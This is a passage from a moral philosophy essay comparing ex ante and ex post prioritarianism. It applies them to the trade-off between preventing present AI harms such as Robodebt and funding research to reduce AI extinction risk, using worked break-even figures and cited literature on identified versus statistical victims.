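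None of these sources reports the harm in good years, so any conversion requires judgement. The calculations below assume that each victim would otherwise have had 60 good years. They subtract five years for each Dutch parent and one for each other victim. One year is probably too much for a claimant who repaid a few hundred dollars, and far too little for someone driven to suicide.

### What are the break-even numbers?

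The break-even number of victims is the total moral value that people lose from the diffuse risk divided by the moral value that one victim loses from the concentrated harm. Each version of prioritarianism calculates a person's loss from the diffuse risk as it did for the 40-year-old woman with a 1 in 400 chance of dying, then adds up these losses.

Suppose there are eight billion people, a quarter each aged 5, 20, 40 and 60, and all of them would otherwise have 80 good years. Extinction would come at once. The victims of the concentrated harm each go from 60 good years to 55, as a family might after years of debt and eviction. The break-even numbers are then:

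| Rule | Risk falls by 1 in a million | Risk falls by 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism (γ = 0) | 78,000 | 780 million |
| Ex ante, γ = 1 | 56,000 | 562 million |
| Ex post, γ = 1 | 118,000 | 1.18 billion |
| Ex ante, γ = 2 | 40,000 | 405 million |
| Ex post, γ = 2 | 319,000 | 3.19 billion |

Every number in the right column is about 10,000 times the corresponding number in the left. The ex post numbers are about 2 times the ex ante numbers at γ = 1 and about 8 times at γ = 2. At γ = 3 the two versions differ by a factor of 56, but almost all of the ex post figure then comes from the deaths of five-year-olds. Someone who does not know whether a policy lowers the risk by 1 in a million or 1 in 100 would therefore learn much more by finding that out than by settling which version is right.

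Ex ante prioritarians need fewer present victims than utilitarians do to put present harms ahead of extinction risk, because the victims start with 60 years and everyone else can expect nearly 80. Ex post prioritarians need more than utilitarians do, because extinction would leave many people with far less than the victims have.

If extinction came in 25 years, the oldest group now alive would already have died and everyone else would be older, so the utilitarian number for a 1 in a million reduction would fall from 78,000 to 40,000. The ex post numbers would fall further, to about 41,000 at γ = 1 and 44,000 at γ = 2, and the gap between the versions would shrink to factors of 1.4 and 2.1. Children born in the meantime would also die young, but they are not among the people now alive. An estimate for 2100 therefore shows little about what present people stand to lose unless it comes with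 some idea of when extinction would happen.

The formula can also run the other way and give the reduction in immediate extinction risk that weighs as much as preventing a whole documented case. At γ = 1:

| Harm prevented | People | Good years lost by each | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 433,000 | 1 | 1 in 670,000 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Dutch benefits scandal | 26,000 | 5 | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 4.5 million |
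| Sexual deepfakes of children | 1.2 million | 1 | 1 in 240,000 | 1 in 510,000 |
| US wrongful arrests | 8 | 1 | 1 in 36 billion | 1 in 76 billion |

Preventing all four would weigh about as much as reducing the risk of immediate extinction by 1 in 160,000 on the ex ante version and 1 in 350,000 on the ex post version. If the true total of present harm were a hundred times larger, the ex ante figure would be about 1 in 1,600. Anyone confident that a policy would lower that risk by a percentage point should therefore fund it on either version. But even a reduction of 1 in 160,000 is a lot to expect from a single grant, and a government that can prevent another Robodebt cheaply has a good case for doing that first.

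The row on wrongful arrests shows how little weight this calculation gives to small groups. Eight arrests weigh less than a 1 in 30 billion change in a risk to everyone, a change nobody could detect. The result would hardly change if each victim lost ten years instead of one. People who think Detroit should still fix its procedures before it pays for anything so speculative probably have in mind what the police owe the people they arrest, which neither version of prioritarianism measures.

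### What if nobody agrees on the probability?

Loi and colleagues object to putting numbers like these into a formula. They argue that expected utility theory works best with observed frequencies, while estimates for advanced AI are personal judgements about something that has never happened. The objection applies equally to ex ante and ex post prioritarianism, since both multiply by p(s). It also applies to the guesses about how well a programme would work.

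Decision-makers who cannot assign precise probabilities will often give something up to avoid the uncertainty. In *Egalitarianism under Severe Uncertainty*, Rowe and Voorhoeve (2018) argue that this caution is permissible and build it into an egalitarian theory. Prioritarians can adopt it too.

One simple cautious rule, adapted from an idea of the economist Leonid Hurwicz, is to evaluate an option under both the most pessimistic and the most optimistic probabilities in the range, then take an average that gives more weight to the pessimistic result. In the examples here, that weight is three quarters.

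Carlie and Dave's coin toss shows what this changes. Suppose the coin may be biased, and all anyone knows is that Carlie's chance of getting 80 rather than 20 is between 30 and 70 per cent. Her expected well-being is then 38 at worst and 62 at best, so her prospect is worth 44 under the rule, and so is Dave's. A sure 45 is better for each of them, so ex ante Pareto favours it. But the toss gives a total of 100 however it lands, while the sure option gives 90, so for a utilitarian, state dominance favours the toss.

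A utilitarian who permits caution on people's behalf thus faces the same conflict between ex ante Pareto and state dominance as prioritarians. Rowe and Voorhoeve conclude that if this caution is permissible, utilitarians must give up a favourite argument against egalitarians, and they must also give it up against prioritarians. Many utilitarians, however, deny that the caution is permissible.

Caution also affects the two versions of prioritarianism differently. Suppose an AI system will wrongly accuse exactly 1,000 of a million claimants, but nobody knows which ones, and each claimant's chance could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 100. If an ex ante prioritarian applies the cautious rule to each person separately, she gives everyone a 0.75 per cent chance, as though there would be 7,500 victims. An ex post prioritarian finds 1,000 victims in every possible outcome, so caution does not change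 her estimate. This gap does not arise for extinction, because the same probability estimate is the most pessimistic one for everybody.

Take again the government that can either repair its welfare software or fund safety research, and suppose that the repair would save 5,000 claimants from losing five good years each. The research would remove one ten-thousandth of the total extinction risk. People disagree about whether that total is 0.01 per cent, LeCun's ceiling, or 10 per cent, the median in the AI Impacts survey. Using the ages and γ = 1 from before, the break-even numbers are:

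| Total risk | Risk falls by | Ex ante | Ex post | Better than saving 5,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 100 million | 560 | 1,180 | No |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 56,000 | 118,000 | Yes |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 560,000 | 1.18 million | Yes |

Ex ante and ex post prioritarianism give the same answer in every row. They disagree only if the total risk is between about 0.04 and 0.09 per cent at γ = 1, or between about 0.016 and 0.12 per cent at γ = 2. Few of the estimates above fall in those ranges. But if the research would remove only a millionth of the risk, the ranges rise a hundredfold, to about 4 to 9 per cent at γ = 1 and 1.6 to 12 per cent at γ = 2. Many experts' estimates fall there, and on those estimates, what to fund would depend on which version is used.

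The cautious rule can strengthen or weaken the case for preventing the catastrophe, depending on what is uncertain. If people disagree only about the total risk, the rule sets it at about 7.5 per cent, near the top of the range, and recommends the research. If they agree that the total risk is 1 per cent but suspect that the research may achieve nothing, the rule gives the research a quarter of its full value. This lowers the ex ante break-even number from 56,000 to 14,000, which is still high enough to recommend the research.

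If both the size of the risk and the usefulness of the research are in doubt, the rule gives the government almost no reason to fund the research. The worst case after funding it is a 10 per cent risk and useless research, and the best case is a 0.01 per cent risk and useful research. The money achieves nothing in the worst case and almost nothing in the best. The break-even number falls to about 140 on the ex ante version and 295 on the ex post version, so the rule implies that the government should repair the software. This seems a serious defect, because the rule considers only the extremes and so gives no weight to the strongest reason to fund the research, which is the possibility that the risk is high and the research works.

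Under a stricter rule, one option counts as better only if it is better at every probability in the range. Neither option meets this condition, because the repair is better at 0.01 per cent and the research is better at 10 per cent. The government then has to choose on other grounds, such as which outcome it could more easily justify to the people affected.

### Do the two causes compete?

The choice between repair and research assumes a fixed budget. If attention to extinction also reduces concern about present harms, funding research has a further downside that is not included in the break-even number.

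*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. All three included Americans, and the second also included British participants. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how serious their impact would be.

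The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. The main evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result was borderline significant after correction for multiple tests (P = 0.051), and the third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce it. Across all groups in the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

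*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the finding as support for a general rule that concerns about AI reinforce one another. The experiments are good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about budgets, because no participant had to divide money or a legislator's time between causes. Participants also read only a few headlines and answered questions straight away, two years before the uproar of September 2026, when people read about extinction for weeks.

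Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when the message is about harms close to home, such as lost jobs and mental health. If that was still true in 2026, public campaigns about extinction may draw little attention away from campaigns about other harms.

Competition for money is more plausible. Loi and colleagues point out that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, has directed $336 million to AI safety research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They think this research absorbs so much of the funding that people neglect immediate risks such as emotional manipulation of users. But the size of the sum does not show that work on immediate risks lost money as a result. That depends on what Open Philanthropy would otherwise have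 done with the money, and it might have spent it on malaria or animal welfare.

Preventing present harms may also lower the risk of extinction. Loi and colleagues suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy, that weaker democracies would coordinate badly, and that badly coordinated governments could not deal with existential threats, though they accept that this needs empirical research. If they are right, the formula implies that a welfare reform that lowered the risk by even 1 in a million through better institutions would gain roughly as much weight as saving another 56,000 severely harmed people on the ex ante version at γ = 1, or 118,000 on the ex post version.

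## Should it matter that present victims can be picked out?

The break-even numbers are calculated as if every victim of a present harm were certain to suffer it, but usually nobody can tell in advance who the victims will be. Before an agency switches on faulty software, an auditor may be able to predict how many claimants it will wrong but not which ones. This uncertainty makes no difference to an ex post prioritarian, but it matters to an ex ante prioritarian because the weight she gives a harm depends on how the risk is spread across people.

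### The trapped miner

Stefánsson's *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances* introduces the issue with a mine collapse. One miner is trapped and will die unless the owners pay for a rescue. The same money would buy safety measures that cut the risk of death for each of 100 other miners by almost one percentage point, so either choice saves about one life on average. The trapped miner is an *identified victim*, someone who already faces a high risk and whom a rescuer can point to. The safety measures would save a *statistical victim*, because nobody can say which of the 100 would otherwise die.

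People tend to favour identified victims. Daniels (2012), in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, recalls Jessica McClure, a child who fell into a Texas well in 1987 and whose family received $700,000 in donations. He contrasts her with the children who will fall into wells next year unless someone caps the wells better. Some of this preference looks like a quirk. Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, describes experiments in which people gave more when the organisers had already chosen the recipients than when they would choose them later, although donors knew they would never learn anything meaningful about the recipients. According to Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015), in *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, this preference leads societies to spend on treatment ahead of prevention.

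Suppose that all the miners are 40 and would otherwise live to 80, and that the safety measures remove a 1 per cent risk of death. An ex post prioritarian gives the two options the same weight. The rescue raises one person's expected years from 40 to 80, which an ex ante prioritarian with γ = 1 counts as a gain of ln 80 − ln 40 = 0.69. The safety measures raise 100 people's expected years from 79.6 to 80, which she counts as a total gain of 0.50. She therefore rescues the trapped miner, and would do so even if the safety measures saved slightly more lives on average.

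The same arithmetic applies to AI. The expected number of early deaths is 800,000 whether 800,000 named people will each die at 40 instead of 80 or eight billion people face a 1 in 10,000 risk of the same loss.

- Ex post, at γ = 1, the named deaths weigh 800,000 × ln 2 ≈ 554,500. The risk weighs 1/10,000 × 8 billion × ln 2, which is the same.
- Ex ante, the named deaths also weigh 554,500. The risk weighs 8 billion × ln(80/79.996) ≈ 400,000.

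The named deaths therefore weigh about 1.39 times as much ex ante, and about twice as much at γ = 2.

The ex ante formula depends only on the size of each person's risk, so this result doesn't depend on whether the victims can be identified. If AI would kill everyone, we could in principle list the victims now, but we don't know whether they will die. With the faulty software, the auditor knows that there will be victims but not who they are.

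Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, separates being identifiable from facing a high risk, using a case in which the decision-maker knows everybody's name. A hundred Texans face certain death, and eight million New Yorkers face a 1 in 10,000 chance that all of them will be killed. The decision-maker can either save the Texans or remove the risk to the New Yorkers, which would save 800 lives on average. Francis notes that ex ante prioritarians may save the Texans if they give enough priority to the worse off. If everyone involved is 40 and would otherwise reach 80, this requires γ above about 5.1, which makes a small gain to someone with 40 years count about 35 times as much as the same gain to someone with 80. If everyone is ten years old, the two options are almost tied at γ = 2. Some contractualists and defenders of partial aggregation would save the Texans at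 any age, because they think a tiny risk of death gives a person too weak a claim to compete with the claim of someone facing certain death.

Suppose instead that a lottery will definitely kill 800 New Yorkers at random. Each resident faces the same 1 in 10,000 risk as before, and the expected number of deaths is unchanged, so both versions of prioritarianism give the lottery the same weight as the small chance that everyone in the city dies, but people generally do not. Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt (2016) argue in *Underprotection of unpredictable statistical lives compared to predictable ones* that even among statistical lives, those that depend on an unpredictable event usually get less care. If so, extinction risk is likely to get less attention than either version recommends, whatever people think about identified victims.

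### How much does it matter who knows?

Suppose an automated system will wrong 100,000 of 10 million benefit claimants, each of whom will fall from 40 good years to 30. If the agency knows which claimants, the ex ante weight of the harm at γ = 1 is 100,000 × ln(40/30) ≈ 28,800. If it doesn't, each claimant has a 1 per cent chance of losing ten years, so each expects 39.9 years, and the weight is 10 million × ln(40/39.9) ≈ 25,000. That is about 13 per cent lower, although the same people will suffer the same losses. The ex post weight is 28,800 either way.

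Present AI harms, then, are not always concentrated in the sense that matters to an ex ante prioritarian. A harm that is certain to happen to somebody may still be a small risk for each person. How much the spread matters depends on how much each victim loses. The table shows how many times as much a loss weighs when it falls on a known victim as when the same expected loss is spread very thinly over people at the same starting level:

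| Good years of each victim | Ex ante, γ = 1 | Ex ante, γ = 2 | Ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 falls to 59 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1 |
| 60 falls to 55 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1 |
| 40 falls to 30 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 80 falls to 40 | 1.39 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 80 falls to 5 | 2.96 | 16.0 | 1 |

Knowing who the victims are adds very little for losses of one or five years, the sizes assumed above for Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal. The ex ante break-even number for a 1 in a million cut in extinction risk was 56,000 people losing five years each. If nobody could tell who those people would be, the number would rise only to 58,500. Knowing who the victims are matters far more for deaths, especially those of children.

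An agency often has partial information about who the victims are. Suppose it can narrow the 100,000 victims down to a group of one million claimants with irregular work, each of whom then has a 10 per cent risk. The ex ante weight is then 12 per cent below the full figure instead of 13. If it can narrow the group to 200,000, so that each member has an even chance of being a victim, the weight is 7 per cent below. A group's higher exposure therefore raises the weight, but only slightly unless the risk to each member is large.

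How well off the group is to begin with matters more than whether its victims can be identified. If the one million people with irregular work can expect 30 good years rather than 40, and the victims are left with 20, the harm weighs about a third more ex ante and about 40 per cent more ex post. An analyst who assigns every claimant the average of 40 will miss this. Critics who emphasise that AI harms fall on people who are already badly off therefore have a stronger point than those who emphasise that the victims are identifiable, and both versions of prioritarianism accept that stronger point.

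In cost-benefit analysis, too, the result can depend on whether anyone knows who the victims will be. Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, discuss a paradox that the philosopher John Broome raised in 1978. A construction project that will kill one unknown worker may pass a cost-benefit test, because each worker would accept a small payment for a small risk. If everyone knew which worker would die, he might demand infinite compensation, and the project would fail the test.

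In their own model, the paradox arises even without certain death. Suppose two people each have $100,000, will survive the year if nothing is built, and get no value from money if they die. A project would pay each of them $12,000 and impose an average 10 per cent risk of death. If neither knows their own risk, each needs about $11,100 in compensation, so the project passes. If they learn that one of them faces a 20 per cent risk and the other none, the one at risk needs $25,000. The average needed is then $12,500, more than the project pays, so it fails. The sum of the two people's expected utilities is the same in both cases, so a utilitarian approves the project either way.

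Hammitt and Treich do not conclude that cost-benefit analysis favours identified people. When analysts value a risk-reducing project by what people would pay for it, better information about who benefits lowers the project's value. Ex ante prioritarianism is more consistent in this respect, since better information about who will be harmed never makes a harm weigh less. But it gives anyone who wants to launch a faulty system a motive not to find out whom it will harm. Hammitt and Treich mention a similar strategic motive for producing or disclosing information.

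### Is a concentrated risk worse?

Daniels originally thought that the preference for identified victims had no moral force, but he changed his mind after considering arguments on both sides. He now believes that reasonable people can disagree about it, which leaves policymakers to decide what to do when people disagree. His own argument, as Żuradzki and Stefánsson report it, is that concentration of risk matters morally. Żuradzki illustrates this with five women in danger. If nobody acts, Alice will die, and so will one of the other four, but nobody knows which. A rescuer can save either Alice or the unknown victim. If she saves Alice, each of the other four still has a 75 per cent chance of surviving, whereas if she saves the unknown victim, Alice has no chance, so Alice is worse off in that sense.

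For Daniels, this can break ties but cannot justify losing additional lives. Ex ante prioritarians go further and would accept some loss of expected lives to save Alice. At γ = 1, if all five women are 40 and would otherwise reach 80, saving her is worth 0.69 and removing the risk to the others is worth 0.53. James (2013), in *When Helping the Victim Matters More Than Helping a Victim*, also argues that there are good moral grounds for distinguishing the two kinds of victim.

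Żuradzki replies with a different case. Five men will all die without help, and the rescuer can either save Anthony for certain or save one of the other four, without knowing which. If chances of survival are goods to be shared fairly, she should give the four a one-in-four chance each and let Anthony die. So the argument from concentrated risk sometimes favours the unidentified person. Ex ante prioritarians agree about this case (0.89 for helping the four against 0.69 for saving Anthony). The case is a serious problem for anyone defending the preference for identified people, but not for ex ante prioritarians, who aren't trying to defend it. They favour people with poor prospects, and without help all five have the same prospects.

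Writing about whether to spend money on treating or preventing HIV, the bioethicists Brock and Wikler object more directly that "statistical lives saved are just as real as identified lives saved". Stefánsson accepts that all lives have equal worth but denies that this settles the matter. Prioritarians who help the worse off of two people do not think that her life is worth more, since they would have helped the other person if the two people's positions had been reversed. This answers the charge of disrespect, but not the complaint that fewer people will be alive afterwards.

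A third objection is that a chance has no value in itself. The philosopher Caspar Hare, whom Żuradzki quotes, argues that if he dies, he is not significantly better off for having had a high chance of living. An ex ante prioritarian can reply without claiming that an unrealized chance benefits anyone. She gives weight to prospects because a decision-maker has to justify a choice to each person before anyone knows how it will turn out.

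Hare nevertheless defends a weak preference for identified people, on different grounds. He thinks that, other things equal, we should concentrate large benefits on one person and spread harms thinly, but only if there is no fact about who would have been saved or harmed. A small technical difference between automated systems can determine whether this condition holds. If the software applies a fixed rule to existing files, there is a fact about which claimants it will wrong, even if nobody has checked. If it uses a language model that picks its words partly at random, there may be no fact about whom it would have wronged had the agency not repaired it. Żuradzki finds this kind of distinction morally arbitrary for vaccines, and it seems no less arbitrary here. In any case, Hare would save two statistical people over one identified person, so his principle could matter only when the numbers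 are close.

### Paying for ignorance

The ex ante formula can also make ignorance look like an improvement. In the claimant example, 100,000 known victims weigh as much as about 115,000 unknown ones. An ex ante prioritarian with γ = 1 must therefore prefer a system that wrongs 114,000 people at random to one that wrongs 100,000 people on a known list. Some people might defend this preference if the random system really gives everyone an equal chance of being wronged, because it singles no one out. The preference is much harder to defend if the only difference is that nobody has checked the files to see who the victims are.

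Stefánsson discusses an example of Nir Eyal's about equal chances. During the Blitz, a power station worker notices that a streetlamp left on makes a nearby house an easy target. Turning it off would cost money, and the bombers would hit another house instead. Eyal doubts that there is a strong reason to pay just to move the danger elsewhere. The equivalent for the welfare agency would be an update that makes just as many errors but spreads them at random instead of concentrating them on identifiable people. An ex ante prioritarian would consider this update as good as saving 13,000 of the 100,000 known victims from harm, while an ex post prioritarian would see no benefit in it. Claimants who have borne most of the errors so far may well think the update is fairer, but neither formula includes fairness in that sense.

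Żuradzki makes a related point with a hypothetical vaccine choice. A virus will kill a million children unless a government vaccinates them. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other works for almost everyone but fails in about 1,000 children who carry a rare gene, and they die. Some ex ante views recommend the risky vaccine if nobody knows who carries the gene, and the safe one if a simple test can identify the carriers, so on these views the right choice depends on laboratory technology.

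This problem affects ex ante prioritarians less. Suppose that the children are five years old and would otherwise live to 80. At γ = 1, learning who carries the gene changes an ex ante prioritarian's choice only if the paralysis deprives each child of between 0.075 and 0.22 good years. Most people would say the loss is greater, and in that case she chooses the risky vaccine even when she knows who will die. At γ = 2, the upper limit is about 1.2 years. Her choices depend on what she knows, but with moderate priority this rarely makes a difference unless the options are already close.

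An opponent will reply that even a small dependence on irrelevant information is objectionable, and that a decision-maker who knows there will be 100,000 victims already knows everything that matters. This objection is a reason to give priority to how lives turn out.

### Priority for survival chances

Stefánsson proposes a view different from both versions, on which an increase in a person's chance of survival matters more the lower that chance already is. To illustrate, he takes the square root of each person's chance and adds up the results. Raising the trapped miner's chance from zero to certainty adds 1. Raising the chances of 100 miners from 80 to 81 per cent adds 0.557 in total, so the owners should rescue the trapped miner, even if the safety measures would save slightly more lives on average. But if the safety measures would raise the chances of 10 million miners from 80 to 90 per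 cent, they would add over 540,000, so the owners should choose safety.

He also wants the preference for identified people to be weaker where everyone is at high risk, such as in poor countries that have to choose between dialysis and blood pressure medicine. His formula has this result. If the other 100 miners have only a 30 per cent chance of survival and the safety measures raise it to 31, their combined gain is 0.905, almost as much as the trapped miner's.

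This sounds like ex ante prioritarianism, and the two agree about the mine. They differ in three ways.

Stefánsson gives priority to chances of survival, not to expected well-being. He leaves open how to rank outcomes, and does not think that chances of a high income, for example, have to be treated the same way. His argument plausibly extends to severe illness or paralysis, but he does not claim to know exactly where it stops. It probably does not cover losing a few years' welfare payments, and it may not cover a wrongful arrest or a sexual deepfake, so his view offers less support to many victims of present AI harms than its name suggests.

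The two versions also start their scales at different points. For a woman of 40 who is about to die, the ex ante version starts from the 40 good years she has already had, while Stefánsson's starts from her chance of survival, which is zero, and the square root rises very steeply from zero. Suppose we can either save one doomed person or give a million doomed people a one in a million chance each. With the square root, the million tiny chances weigh 1,000 times as much as the one certain rescue. On the ex ante version with γ = 1, they weigh only 1.44 times as much if everyone is 40 and could reach 80. Stefánsson accepts that his view favours the million and replies that any theory that adds up benefits has to let very small ones count.

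The last difference is in what counts as a chance. Stefánsson means objective chances, which do not depend on what the decision-maker knows. On the theory he has in mind, a coin toss has a real 50 per cent chance of landing heads even if physics already determines how it will land. If the welfare software follows a fixed rule, it is natural to say that the people it will wrong are already at high risk, whether or not anyone has run an audit. The agency cannot then improve matters by not running one. The drawback is that the relevant chances may be unknown. A survey of AI researchers reports how likely they believe a catastrophe to be, and the objective chance, if there is one, may be quite different.

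In some respects Stefánsson's view is closer to the ex post version. Suppose one policy gives Ann and Bob survival chances of 39 and 60 per cent, with a coin toss deciding who gets which. A second policy does the same with chances of 30 and 70 per cent. The second gives each of them a slightly better overall chance, 50 per cent against 49.5. But Stefánsson applies the square root to the chances people have after the coin lands. Whichever way it lands, the square roots add up to 1.40 for the first policy and 1.38 for the second. He therefore prefers the first, as an ex post prioritarian typically would if the numbers were levels of well-being.

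Yet when two patients need the only available kidney, Stefánsson would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. An ex post prioritarian is indifferent if the patients are alike, because one lives and one dies in every case. Stefánsson concedes that his preference violates state dominance unless descriptions of outcomes include the chances people had. He also has to explain why the hospital should not toss the coin again once one patient has lost and has no chance left. He answers that the first toss already satisfied both patients' claims as well as possible, whereas a mine collapse changes what people can claim.

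His treatment of large groups is the most relevant to extinction. A boat has capsized, leaving four people in one lifeboat and one in another, and rescuers can reach only one lifeboat. Under the square root, they should hold a lottery that gives the four a 94 per cent chance and the one a 6 per cent chance. Prioritarians of either kind, with γ between 0 and 2 and people of 40 who could reach 80, would save the four without a lottery. Stefánsson suggests that the value of extra chances may start to rise again when a person is very close to certain survival, so that going from 99 to 100 per cent counts for more than going from 59 to 60. This would reduce the risk of saving the smaller group.

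Almost everyone threatened by extinction is close to certain survival in any given year. With the plain square root, 800,000 named deaths weigh twice as much as a 1 in 10,000 risk to eight billion people, a larger bonus than the ex ante version gives at γ = 1. Stefánsson's amendment shrinks this bonus and could eliminate or reverse it. He says he cannot give a precise figure for how steeply the value rises near certainty, so we cannot tell from his view whether the deaths or the risk is worse.

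## Why apply priority to people's prospects?

Ex ante prioritarians have to accept some awkward results, such as preferring that nobody finds out whom a faulty system will harm. They accept these because they think ex post prioritarianism gives the wrong answer in a simpler case, when a choice affects only one person. Otsuka and Voorhoeve, who are egalitarians, raised this objection against prioritarianism in general in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (2009), but it does not apply to the ex ante version.

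### One patient and two treatments

One version of their example concerns a patient called Anandi. She is equally likely to develop a severe or a slight impairment, and her doctor has to choose a treatment before anyone knows which. The choice affects nobody else. With a square-root priority function (γ = 0.5), the scores are:

| Treatment | Severe impairment | Slight impairment | Expected well-being | Ex post score |
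|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.323 |
| Riskier | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2.288 |

An ex post prioritarian chooses the safer treatment if their γ is above about 0.38. An ex ante prioritarian chooses the riskier treatment whatever their γ, because it gives higher expected well-being.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve measure well-being by the preferences among gambles that a person would have if she thought clearly and only about her own interests. Any caution Anandi has is therefore already included in the numbers. If the riskier treatment has the higher expected well-being, a clear-headed Anandi would choose it for her own sake, so a reasonable wish to play safe doesn't justify giving her the safer one. The ex post prioritarian adds further caution that benefits neither Anandi nor anyone else.

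### The separateness of persons

John Rawls complained that utilitarians do not take seriously the distinction between persons. They let one person's gain make up for another's loss, as if both belonged to a single life. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think ex post prioritarians also make the opposite mistake. Within a single life, a chance of a gain can make up for a risk of a loss, because the same person faces both. But an ex post prioritarian weighs Anandi's possible loss of 2 against her possible gain of 3 exactly as if they would fall on two different people.

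Now suppose that Bernard will certainly develop the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one, and that the doctor has to give both the same treatment. The riskier treatment takes 2 from Bernard, who is worse off, and gives 3 to Chimwala. Bernard has a complaint that Anandi lacked, since he never had any prospect of the gain. His claim competes with Chimwala's, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve think Bernard's should count for more.

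Ex ante prioritarians agree with them about both cases. Bernard and Chimwala face no uncertainty, so an ex ante prioritarian adds the square roots of their actual levels, gets 4.65 for the safer treatment and 4.58 for the riskier, and chooses the safer one. Ex post prioritarians also choose the safer treatment for Bernard and Chimwala, but they choose it for Anandi too, by the same margin per person.

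The agreement ends when nobody knows which of two people is badly off. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) imagines that one of Tom and Ted is at level 10 and the other is at 80, and that each is equally likely to be the worse off. We can raise whoever is at 10 to 20, or raise whoever is at 80 to 91. Each man's expected level is 50 if we help the worse off and 50.5 if we help the better off, so an ex ante prioritarian would help the man at 80. According to Parfit, Otsuka thinks we should help the man at 10. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2018) conclude in *Equality versus Priority* that egalitarian views do better at respecting both the unity of each life and the separateness of different lives. Their argument therefore gives the ex ante version only partial support.

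Parfit thinks their middle position is unstable. Removing Ted from the case changes nothing for Tom, because each act still has the same chance of helping him by the same amount. If Tom turns out to be at 10 and has a justified complaint when Ted exists, he should have the same complaint when Ted does not. Parfit concludes that we should help the badly off person in both cases. But an ex ante prioritarian can agree that the cases are alike and conclude instead that we should do what is expectably better for Tom in both. So Parfit's argument counts against treating the two cases differently, but doesn't by itself support the ex post version.

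Parfit's other argument is stronger. He denies that an act must be wrong if it is expectably worse for everyone, because "expectably worse" can hide something we know. When Tom and Ted are at different levels, we know that one of them is at 10 and will stay there if we help the other. That seems to me the best objection anyone has made to the ex ante verdict in that case. But it does not apply when people's fates are tied together, which is where the ex ante version is strongest. If Tom and Ted are either both at 10 or both at 80, there is an even chance that nobody loses anything when we choose the act with the higher expectation.

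Toby Ord's coin toss, which gives two people either 4 each or 100 each, also ties their fates together. The ex post prioritarian who turned it down for a sure 36 and 49 gave up expected well-being for both people, and Ord (2015), in *A New Counterexample to Prioritarianism*, sees little to recommend such a choice. She cannot defend it by appealing to equality, as someone could defend the sure option with Carlie and Dave, because the toss leaves both people equally well off however it lands and her option does not. At γ = 1, an ex post prioritarian would even choose 21 each for sure over the toss, which has an expected value of 52 each, and her only reason would be that the toss might leave both people at 4.

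### A gamble that everyone shares

Developing advanced AI could be a gamble of this kind. Suppose that everyone is 40 and will live to 80 without it. With it, there is an 85 per cent chance that better medicine lets everyone live to 90, and a 15 per cent chance that everyone dies immediately, after 40 good years. These numbers are illustrative, chosen to make the two versions disagree.

The gamble raises each person's expected lifetime from 80 years to 0.85 × 90 + 0.15 × 40 = 82.5, so ex ante prioritarians accept it at any γ. An ex post prioritarian at γ = 1 narrowly refuses it, because 0.85 × ln 90 + 0.15 × ln 40 = 4.378 is less than ln 80 = 4.382. She would be refusing something that improves everyone's prospects equally, and she could not name anyone whose interests she was protecting against someone else's.

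In real populations, however, not everyone is 40. If a quarter of people are 5, a quarter 20, a quarter 40 and a quarter 60, the same gamble changes their expected lifetimes from 80 years to 77.25, 79.5, 82.5 and 85.5. The two younger groups lose because they risk more years for a gain of only ten. Since the gamble is no longer better for everyone, ex ante Pareto, the principle on which the case for the ex ante version relies, does not apply, and the children have a competing claim, as Bernard did.

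The table shows the highest risk of extinction that each rule would accept for the ten extra years:

| Rule | Everyone is 40 | Ages 5, 20, 40 and 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 20% | 17.0% |
| Ex ante, γ = 1 | 20% | 16.9% |
| Ex ante, γ = 2 | 20% | 16.8% |
| Ex post, γ = 1 | 14.5% | 8.4% |
| Ex post, γ = 2 | 10% | 2.2% |

With mixed ages, ex ante prioritarians still accept a 15 per cent risk, because the older groups gain more than the younger ones lose and everyone's prospects are already fairly similar. Giving more priority to the worse off hardly changes this. Including children cuts the risk that ex post prioritarians accept by nearly half at γ = 1 and by more than three quarters at γ = 2. With mixed ages and a 10 per cent risk, an ex ante prioritarian would take the gamble at either γ, and an ex post prioritarian would refuse it.

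### Jones and Bostrom on the gamble

Two writers have studied gambles like this one in detail, though neither compares the ex ante and ex post versions. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how long a utilitarian planner should run an AI system that each year makes the economy grow by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. The planner weighs extra consumption against lost lives. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. The planner should keep running the system until that ratio rises from six to ten, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

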